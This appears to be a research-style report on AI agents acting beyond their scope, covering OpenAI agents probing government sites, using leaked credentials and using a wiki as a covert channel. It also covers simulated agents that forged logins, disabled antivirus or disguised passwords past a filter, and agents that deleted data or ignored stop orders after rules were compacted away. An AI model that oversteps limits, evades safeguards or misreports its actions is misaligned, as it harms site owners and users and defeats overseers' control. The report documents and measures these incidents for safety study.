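| Data USA, a site for US public statistics | May 28 | Education data | Twelve requests with attempted exploits | No sign of success |
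| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 attack attempts among 899 requests | Apparently failed |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | School counsellor and bullying figures | One crude attempt to bypass a filter, among more than 200,000 requests | Failed |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Medicine statistics | Probes, then a request to a pre-production server | Obtained a public file |

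The Australian institute's firewall blocked the agents' requests to the main site and their attempts to exploit it. The agents then fetched the same kind of file from the pre-production server, a copy of the site for testing changes, which lacked the same protection. The file was public, so the institute lost no secrets, but its control on automated visitors had failed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to prevent this weakness.

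Agents also tended to escalate in steps. In the earliest clear case, from March 6, an agent tried several ways to get the same table of Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put a small program into a web address for urlquery.net to run, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) recounts.

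Cable and colleagues worked from public traces and could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they inferred which company was responsible. They link the Data USA and Australian institute cases directly to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. Their evidence in the Education Department case is circumstantial. The requests match a question about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to pupils reported as victims of racial bullying. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a set of web-research problems published by Google. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai".

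OpenAI is a likely but unproven source of the Education Department requests, because anyone can type a tag and any developer can use a public benchmark. Volunteers writing in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported in October that other developers' models, including MiniMax and Grok models, had tried to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs, though no attempt is known to have succeeded. OpenAI has said that it is investigating, and the department said that its reviews found no impact on its website or databases. Cable and colleagues do not confidently name a developer in the Canadian archive case.

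OpenAI accepts responsibility for two other American cases. In the first, an agent found login credentials for the Census Bureau exposed online and used them to retrieve data. The data was public, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should not have used the credentials. In the larger Hugging Face incident, agents also logged in with keys that somebody else had published. In the second case, agents copied public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and one posted some of it on an online forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*. The headline's word "infiltrated" is hard to justify for the regulator's sites, because OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's credentials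 or reached anything private.

The known cases may understate what happened. On June 14, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with urlquery.net, where account holders can make their scans private. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, reached a similar conclusion after 48 hours of work with public data. They work for Asymmetric Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but they sensibly caution that public evidence alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods erased records or left them inaccessible. Cable and colleagues have found no instance in their data of an agent obtaining non-public information. The Medicare case, in which an agent did, became known because OpenAI told the Australian government.

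### Public pages as shared storage

Agents have also used unintended access to write rather than read. In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web-research tasks discovered that they could edit DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intended the agents' environment to allow reading from the internet but not writing to it. The agents used the wiki to exchange answers and ways of finding them, and they kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages.

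A group of researchers called the Nightingale Group came across the pages in August and shared a report with Reuters, which published the story on September 4. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined and suspected that about 17,000 of them were edits by agents.

The agents could probably edit the wiki because OpenAI's sandbox let through requests that fetch a page. Web software distinguishes these from requests that submit something, and by convention a fetch changes nothing. Willison thinks the sandbox relied on this convention. The wiki's software, which is more than 20 years old, doesn't follow it, so an agent could save an edit by fetching a specially written address. Willison also wondered how so many agents found the same obscure site. He guesses that training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it,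 so that the model learned the site's name, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

A site that follows the convention can still store a message. Vanderbilt University had a public page of visitor statistics that listed the web addresses visitors had requested. Fortune (2026) reported that agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries for FBI crime data into a log that anyone could read. The log also exposed one user's access key. Nobody had edited the page, and a rule that lets agents fetch pages but not submit data would have allowed every request, because the requested address can itself carry information out.

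Once the first report was public, outsiders quickly found more. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. He belongs to an online group called Swarmchasers, which traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Agents made nearly 30 edits to one of these sites, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

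Accounts differ on how serious this was and on how OpenAI handled it. Some reports wrote that agents had "hijacked" the wiki. A later Reuters story, The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), says that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. The later story describes the technique more accurately, since the wiki accepted edits from strangers, but the administrator still had to clean up thousands of pages.

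SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) noted that OpenAI first told Reuters it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not had the chance to review. OpenAI confirmed the incident within days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. These facts are compatible because OpenAI already knew about the wiki, even though it had not seen the outside report.

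OpenAI's agents have also posted images provided by users to public image-hosting sites, and the company disclosed 53 instances in late September. The links did not appear in any public list, but anyone who had one could open it. OpenAI did not describe the images and would not say whether they showed identifiable people. Most had reportedly been removed by the time of the disclosure, and the company was working to remove the rest. OpenAI's count is the only one available, since outsiders could not easily have found these cases. There were far fewer of these cases than edits to the wiki, but the wiki agents were mostly sharing answers to test questions, whereas these images belonged to people who had not agreed to their publication.

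### A simulated company

Researchers can seldom rerun a real incident and watch what happens, so Irregular, the firm that supplied Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, also built a fictional company with its own servers and internal applications. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents based on leading commercial models did office work at this company under system prompts with no mention of security or hacking.

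In one experiment, a lead agent asked a second agent to retrieve a document from a company's internal wiki. The second agent reported that the wiki had denied it access, but the lead agent insisted that it find another way. The second agent then read the wiki's source code, found a secret key that a programmer had left there, and used it to forge an administrator's login and retrieve the document.

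In another experiment, a single agent managing a backup server was asked to download a file. The file was malware, and Windows Defender, the machine's standard protection, blocked it. The agent tried to switch Defender off but lacked the rights. It then found an administrator's password in a script, used it to disable Defender, and downloaded the malware, which completed its task.

Irregular's remaining experiment fits the idea of unintended means less well, because the goal itself was illegitimate. Two agents were drafting social media posts from technical documents, and a malicious user asked for a post that included the passwords in those documents. A filter blocked the post. One agent persuaded the other that management had approved it, and together they disguised the passwords in the text so that the filter would not recognise them.

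Irregular says that agents behaved like this in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to compare with other tests. It also says that deliberately unsafe design was not the cause. That claim needs some qualification, because Irregular built an environment where a blocked agent could reach a usable key or password. Many real companies also leave credentials within reach, however, and Irregular cites two cases outside the laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was blocked by a login barrier, found another way to gain full control of the machine, and used it without asking. Another model collected access tokens from its surroundings, including one it had identified as another user's.

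### Notifications and official inquiries

By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected them, but it has not published a list. The company contacts an organisation if a model may have bypassed its security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. Its anonymised summaries include agents that used exposed credentials, reached internal systems or made changes to websites that someone had to clean up. The notifications cover very different degrees of harm. For example, OpenAI notified Chicago's city government about an agent that had taken publicly available information from a municipal website.

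SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet in training and evaluation. He acknowledged that disclosure had been slower than the company would have liked and said it was ranking cases by severity. That order is reasonable for an internal review, but the owner of a minor site may wait months to learn what caused the heavy traffic on their server.

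In a letter of September 9, the Office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until September 24 to describe every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI still had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. In a footnote to its earlier reply, OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but had not described or counted them. Casar also asked about reports, which OpenAI had not addressed, that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

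In Australia, the government opened an investigation into the Medicare case, and the Senate called on Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify.

Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators, and METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The investigation is separate from METR's November 5 report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

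## How often this happens and what triggers it

Nobody has measured how often agents use unintended means in ordinary work. Calculating a rate would require counts of incidents and of all the tasks agents carried out, and companies publish neither in full. The evidence comes from collections of reported incidents and from simulations in which researchers change one condition at a time. Simulations are better for identifying triggers, but their percentages apply to scenarios that researchers chose.

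### Incident catalogues

The Replit rebuild described earlier is part of a larger project called ROGUE-AI. Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web for agent failures first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and they found 253. Other agents checked each record against the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76 records. In one case, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

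The researchers kept an incident if they could verify it, the agent had chosen the harmful action, and they could rebuild it without training a model. The 199 incidents they kept consist of the 72 cases of real-world harm and 89 demonstrated attacks mentioned earlier, 28 incidents from developers' own evaluations, and 10 from reports on attack campaigns.

The label closest to unintended means is "goal overreach", which covers agents that left their scope, tampered with tests or a shutdown, or escaped a sandbox. It applies to 27 of the 199 incidents, 21 of them in developers' evaluation environments. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 10 were goal overreach. Only six overreach cases happened outside evaluation environments, so at least four of those 10 must have been tests that harmed outsiders, as in the Hugging Face case. "Wrong target" was more common among the 72, with 23 incidents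 in which the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. Most of these were accidents.

This report's definition of unintended means is wider than goal overreach, so it also covers some, but not all, of another 28 incidents. In 21 of them, labeled "unchecked authority", the agent stayed close to its request but did something consequential that, in an organisation run by people, would have been subject to a limit or needed someone's confirmation. For example, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. In the other seven, the agent broke an explicit instruction. Counting none of the 28 gives 10 of 72 incidents, about one in seven, and counting all of them gives 38, just over half. Even with the higher count, much of the reported harm was accidental.

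Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The increase could come from wider use of agents or from more attentive reporting, especially after developers began searching their own records in July. The catalogue can't separate these explanations. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, far more than any other company's, but Wang and colleagues think these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base.

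The results depend heavily on the rule for including incidents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) included an incident only if a developer, evaluator, government body or regulator had published its own account of it. Of the 22 incidents that qualified, 12 came from evaluations and only one, the Replit deletion, came from ordinary deployment. The low deployment count reflects who publishes reports more than where agents are safe, because developers can read the transcripts of their own tests, while customers whose agents misbehave at work rarely write formal reports.

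METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, so it leaves out most accidents. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, where staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the cases that seemed most interesting. Another 21 come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes most of the public cases arose in real use. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones.

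In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent combined overreach with deception, but none effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR first published the 44 cases in May 2026, two months before agents on the Hugging Face message board learned to falsify the record of their tool calls.

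*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of incidents and uses the loosest definition. The researchers, a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, coded 695 incidents from two public repositories and found a "boundary violation" in 261. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another, an image generator, which is barely an agent, lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Boundary violations made up about 38% of cases both where people took part in each step and where the system worked mostly alone. The researchers warn that their counts describe what people reported and not how often failures happen, so the similar rates do not show that autonomy makes no difference.

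### Impossible tasks and missing exits

Bouke's smaller set is more useful for finding triggers because the audit covered the same questions for every incident. In six of the 22 incidents, the agent could not have completed its task within its scope, and nine reports gave too little information to tell. In all seven incidents that involved several agents, the agents communicated through an improvised channel, such as a package repository or a public wiki. In 13 of the 22, the agent carried on where it could have stopped or asked for help.

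The feasibility figure is the least reliable of these. A second coder, who answered the same question without seeing the first coder's answers, agreed with the first on only 55% of the incidents. Most disagreements were about whether a report had enough detail to support any judgement, so six is better read as the number of fairly clear cases than as a total.

The Hugging Face message board points the same way, since 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Bouke compares these with the other 700 tasks:

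$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

A never-solved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Stuck agents have more reason to ask for help, and they asked on the board, so this ratio doesn't measure how much more likely they were to attack anyone.

Bouke also sets out a simple model of why impossible tasks are risky. A run consists of up to $K$ attempts. At each attempt, the agent completes the task within scope with probability $s$, stops safely with probability $g$, or produces an effect outside its scope with probability $e$. Otherwise it tries again. If these probabilities stay constant and $h = s + g + e$, the chance that the agent has left its scope by attempt $K$ is

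$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $e$ is 1% and $s$ is 10%, and that the agent never stops voluntarily. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of leaving its scope is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, because it usually finishes first. If the task is impossible, $s$ falls to zero, and the chance reaches 63% after 100 attempts and keeps rising towards certainty. Giving the agent a 10% chance of stopping at each attempt brings the figure back to about 9%, the same as when the task can be done.

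The constant probabilities are unrealistic, since the agents in the earlier cases often tried harmless methods first and escalated when these failed. But some evidence supports the point about exits. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When researchers let GPT-5 flag a task for a human, its cheating rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 54% to 9%. The published totals don't show whether the model stopped on tasks where it would otherwise have cheated or became less inclined to cheat in general.

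An agent's way to quit also has to work. In January, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abandon its exercise because a command was misconfigured, and it tried to give up seven more times. A tally of outcomes would count it as an agent that never stopped, even though it repeatedly tried to.

The model splits $e$ into the probability that an agent attempts something outside its scope and the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the environment had an open route to the internet, so the second probability was probably high. The probability of an attempt is unknown because incident reports seldom count attempts that a barrier blocked. Bouke also examined 102 published evaluations of agent safety, and at most 11 kept the records needed to separate the two probabilities. Without those records, a test's headline rate reflects both the agent's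 behaviour and the strength of the barriers around it. The rate also depends on how many steps the testers allowed.

### Rebuilding an incident without its cause

Wang and colleagues treat a news report as a causal claim. The report describes a task, an environment and some feature of that environment, the hazard, which it blames for the harm. To test the claim, a coding agent builds an offline copy of the scene and a matched control, a second copy that lacks only the hazard. Researchers then run the same model in both. For a model $M$, a hazard $H$ and a harm $h$, the effect of the hazard is

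$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)].$$

The notation $do(H)$ means that the experimenters added the hazard themselves rather than finding it there. If the two copies differ only in the hazard, the difference between their harm rates estimates $\tau_M$.

Before any real test, a reckless script must cause the harm in the first copy and be unable to cause it in the control. A model from another company also works through the task to confirm that an ordinary approach leads to the hazard, without pressure or hints that were not in the original report. Software determines whether harm occurred by inspecting the files, database rows, sent messages or network log at the end. The agents' own accounts would not have been reliable enough, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

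The Medicare case shows how the effect is calculated. In the rebuilt portal, the browser holds a saved sign-in that opens a restricted area. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each ran three times with this hazard in place. They entered the restricted area in 14 of these 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions, so the estimated effect is $14/15 - 0/30$, or 0.93. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna stayed out in the one remaining session, and the researchers then tested it 30 more times. It entered in 21 of those sessions and in none of 60 control sessions, so 0.70 is the better estimate for that model.

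This is strong evidence that current models will use a login left where they can find it during ordinary research, but weaker evidence about the June incident, which involved a different model, still in training, on a live government website. When a public report doesn't explain how an incident happened, the rebuild has to use a plausible mechanism.

### Results across 108 rebuilds

The project produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. With the hazard present, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, and no model exceeded 1% in the controls. In the nine rebuilds labelled goal overreach, the rates were 21% to 45%, with no harm in the controls, so agents repeated this kind of incident at least as readily as the accidental ones. In the wrong-target rebuilds, the rates were 17% to 21%.

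Every rebuild starts from a situation where something had already gone wrong, so none of these figures estimates how often agents misbehave at work.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 rebuilds, but the five current models caused harm at least once in only 57 of them, or 53%. Another 23 counted as reproduced because an older or weaker model caused harm, and 16 more counted after the researchers allowed more turns, restored a missing detail or otherwise revised the scenario. Of the 12 that never reproduced, three were escapes from test environments in which nothing in the rebuilt task gave the agent a reason to leave. Public reports often omit the earlier conversation and tool outputs that led to the harmful step, so a rebuild without them may lack the actual trigger.

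The scenario affected harm rates far more than the model did. Differences between rebuilds accounted for 75% of the variation, differences between types of root cause for 18%, and differences between models for 2%. This is partly because 51 rebuilds produced no harm with any of the five models and 18 produced harm with all of them. In the remaining 39, some models caused harm and others didn't, so the choice of model can still matter a good deal in a particular setting. The researchers later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the rebuilds. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the older five on the same rebuilds. A safety filter had returned empty replies on 30 of the others, so the newer model's harm rate on those is unknown.

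To check how far the rebuilds can be trusted, the researchers ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, unattended, through ten scenarios involving destructive actions. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, almost the same rate as the same models in the project's own simple harness. That is reassuring, but the scenarios were mostly about lost or leaked files, not agents exceeding a boundary to reach a goal. In a second check, another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their written records without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rate was similar, but the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The pattern across many rebuilds is therefore more reliable than the result for any single case.

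### What the agents saw before the harmful step

To find out why agents went wrong, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and went back to the first harmful step in each. They had the same model redo that step five times with everything unchanged, and then five times under each of several edits, such as removing the task's request for the step or adding a warning. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

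At least one edit met this standard in 118 sessions. In 63 of them, the task called for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent to take it. In 53, the agent had never seen the hazard, and a warning at either of two points would have helped. Many sessions had more than one cause. These sessions were largely accidents. In another 42 sessions, the model kept taking the step and no edit made enough difference, not even a warning immediately beforehand. These cases are closer to an agent pressing on regardless, and most came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (22) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (15). Another 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated, and 34 fitted none of these descriptions.

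The transcripts support distinguishing agents that overlook a danger from agents that notice a limit and disregard it. In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a judging model found that the agent had never mentioned the hazard in its text before acting. In 64 of these sessions, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and attacked it anyway. Both kinds of agent may do similar damage, but making the danger more visible mainly helps with the first.

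Pressure and convenience also affected how often agents caused harm. In a smaller set of rebuilds that the models repeated most often, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Removing the pressure from the task reduced this to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. The agents also mostly took the most direct path they knew. Some scenes already contained a safe way to finish, such as a command that ran the tests on a temporary database, but harm stayed between 67% and 100% when the task did not mention it. Naming the safe route in the task reduced harm to between 17% and 60%.

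Ambiguous instructions can have a similar effect. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly makes small changes to the wording of harmless computer tasks, based on how an agent responds, to find versions that lead to damage. In one, the user wanted an account with limited privileges on a machine, and the agent weakened the login settings for every account on it. The search succeeded for up to 72.5% of the starting variations with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Because the system was designed to find harmful wordings, that percentage measures how easy they are to find, not how often a user would type one by chance.

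### A shared board and a read-only mirror

ROGUE-AI recreates only the start of the Hugging Face incident, when agents that could not finish their tasks began using a channel nobody had assigned to them. The researchers ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their tasks because they lacked a decryption key, which a note said had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it.

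Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 asked for one in a post. The first request came 62 seconds after the run began. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the same line of the file listed a read-only mirror instead of the board. The agents could still have used the board, but none of the 70 posted anything.

The result isolates the effect of the listing quite well, since the agents had the same problem and the same access both times. It doesn't show that the agents did anything wrong, because asking a colleague on a visible board for a misdirected key is arguably reasonable. The agents that held keys never opened the board, so no key changed hands and the experiment could not include the break-in that followed in the real case.

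### Listing the action and stating its payoff

Kanchi tested the same idea with actions that were clearly outside the agent's scope. In the main experiment, two copies of one model each prepare a software release on a shared system. Each agent's written assignment covers its own release, but its account can also cancel the other agent's jobs. Both agents need the same limited pool of machines before a deadline, and one starts behind. Here, a crossing means a successful change to something that belongs to the other agent.

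The experiment varied the incentive, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent as an option, and whether it stated what that action would achieve. The tool for carrying it out was available throughout. To set the incentive, Kanchi used the reward

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,A + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(100 + A - B),$$

where $A$ is the agent's own score and $B$ is the other agent's. With $\lambda = 0$, only its own result counts. With $\lambda = 1$, only the difference between the two counts. An agent that scores 0 while its rival scores 100 then receives nothing, but if it cancels the rival's job and both score 0, it receives 50.

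Each combination ran in 52 episodes per model. The table gives the number of episodes with a crossing.

| Incentive | Action listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
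| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No model crossed unless the prompt listed the action, even when it had a competitive reason to and a tool that would have worked. When the action was listed, competition clearly increased crossings for Sonnet 4.5, but the increases for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. Adding the payoff increased crossings for all three. The models' written reasoning fits this pattern, since they mentioned the reward formula or the agent's standing against its rival in 88% of the crossings Kanchi examined in this environment.

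An action probably does not have to be listed for a model to take it. The unlisted conditions produced no crossings in 52 episodes, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and GLM-5 returned no text in roughly a third of its calls in two of those conditions. Kanchi writes that no model crossed in an earlier test, set in a queue of security incidents, when the action was absent from the list, but the published results show one GLM-5 crossing in ten episodes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not choosing from a list and found flaws and credentials for themselves over far longer runs, so leaving an action off the list does not protect against an agent that has time to explore.

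The setting may also have been harsher than it looks. A simulation showed that an agent playing perfectly could finish its release in time without touching the other agent's, but the agent that started behind never managed this in any of 1,247 episodes. The legitimate route was close to impossible for the models tested. This difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models still crossed when Kanchi later built a version of the security queue in which both agents could comfortably finish. With no defence in place, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 episodes, DeepSeek in 24 and GLM-5 in three.

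### Newer models that declined

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross in any of their 100 episodes. This total slightly overstates their restraint, because 20 of those episodes did not list the action, and older models hardly ever crossed in that condition either. The difference is clearer in the security queue with the action listed and its effect stated, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine out of ten episodes and each newer Claude model crossed in none. With only ten episodes per model, the true rate for either newer Claude model could still be as high as about 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. GPT-6 Astra had no crossings in the same queue, but it returned no text on more than 90% of its calls, so this result is weak evidence of restraint.

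This large gap between models seems to conflict with ROGUE-AI's finding that the choice of model explained only 2% of the variation, but the two results measure different things. ROGUE-AI averaged over 108 scenes, and in most of them the agent did not recognise any danger, while Kanchi gave each model one plainly described temptation. Newer training may improve an agent's behaviour more when the agent recognises the choice it is making.

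About 88% of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, while only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope. Sonnet 5.5, for example, rejected "a tempting shortcut of sabotaging incident-a" because it would hurt the other participant. Every boundary crossing available to the models would have set another agent back, so the experiment can't show whether they would also decline one that looked harmless, such as deleting a user's promotional emails when she had asked only for a list.

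## Why a rule in the prompt does not bind an agent

The easiest way to keep an agent within its scope is to write the limit into its prompt, for example by telling it to change nothing this week or to ask before deleting anything. Such rules affect what agents do, but a rule is only part of the text that the model processes when it chooses a tool call. Developers train models to give some instructions more weight than others, which makes a model more likely to follow a rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model emits a call that breaks the rule, an ordinary harness runs the call without checking it against the rule.

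A written rule therefore works only if it is in the prompt when the model chooses what to do. The model must also recognise that the rule covers the action, not mistake another message for permission, and give the rule more weight than finishing the task. Each of these conditions has failed in practice.

### A code freeze that did not hold

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a code freeze. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that Lemkin had given eleven separate warnings in capital letters during the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), his remark about eleven warnings instead follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. It's unclear which order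 he had repeated so often, but according to both accounts he had forbidden the changes.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some database queries returned no results. That explanation deserves little trust, because it also told him that he could not restore the data, and he later restored it.

Nobody has published the prompt as it stood when the agent deleted the database, and after more than 100 hours of work the warnings might no longer have been in it. That is a less likely explanation for July 20, when Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze and, by his account, the agent broke it in their first exchange of the day. He concluded that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in tools of this kind.

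Replit responded with technical changes rather than stronger wording. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery of old versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit code. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent had ignored every warning. But they would not have stopped it from editing code during a freeze, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would fully solve that problem.

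### Rules lost when the harness shortens the prompt

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Anything the summary omits is no longer in the text the model reads.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. Her message, quoted by Willison, ended "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Within three minutes she had sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going until she ran to the computer and ended the process. The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists the loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*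 records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

Yue believes that her large inbox triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had already removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's standing instructions. Her explanation is plausible for the start of the incident, but it doesn't explain why her later messages had no effect. They may not have reached the model while it was working, or it may have received them but not followed them.

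Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the first part of the explanation with a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked an agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval, let the session grow until the harness compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

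The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. This is good evidence that losing the rule caused most of the deletions. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so it sometimes broke an instruction it had just received. The summary may have contributed, because in one session it had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

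Summaries tend to preserve the goal and the progress made so far, because the agent needs both to continue. A prohibition from the start of the session looks less useful, so a summary is more likely to omit it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on requests that broke a rule given earlier, such as emailing a contract outside the company. With the rule in full view, no model broke it in 189 episodes. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from none for one model to 59% for two others. When Chen edited a summary by hand for one of the models, that model broke the rule in 60% of episodes with the rule left out and in none with it put back.

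These summaries were deliberately short, so the rates are probably higher than many users would see. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the rule's survival rate rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction loses more rules. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) explicitly prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to keep safety rules, but the model's summaries retained 53% of them after one round and 10% by the fifth. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found slower losses, with about one of three rules missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth.

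How much compaction weakens a rule depends on where the rule appears. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, but not at all when it was in a system message that the harness left intact. After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved the approval requirement as a hard rule in its memory, which Chen's results suggest is one of the weaker places to put it.

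A harness can also keep a separate list of the user's rules and attach it after every compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, ordinary summaries kept 17% of rules on average, while a small model that collected rules from the user's messages kept more than 90%. Models then chose the compliant answer on 93% to 96% of test questions. This largely prevents rules from disappearing, but it still relies on the agent to follow them.

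### One word taken as permission

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that acted against a decision it had acknowledged hours earlier. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations for a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. It had recommended installing a new developer tool immediately. A second agent, assigned to oversight, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the instruction.

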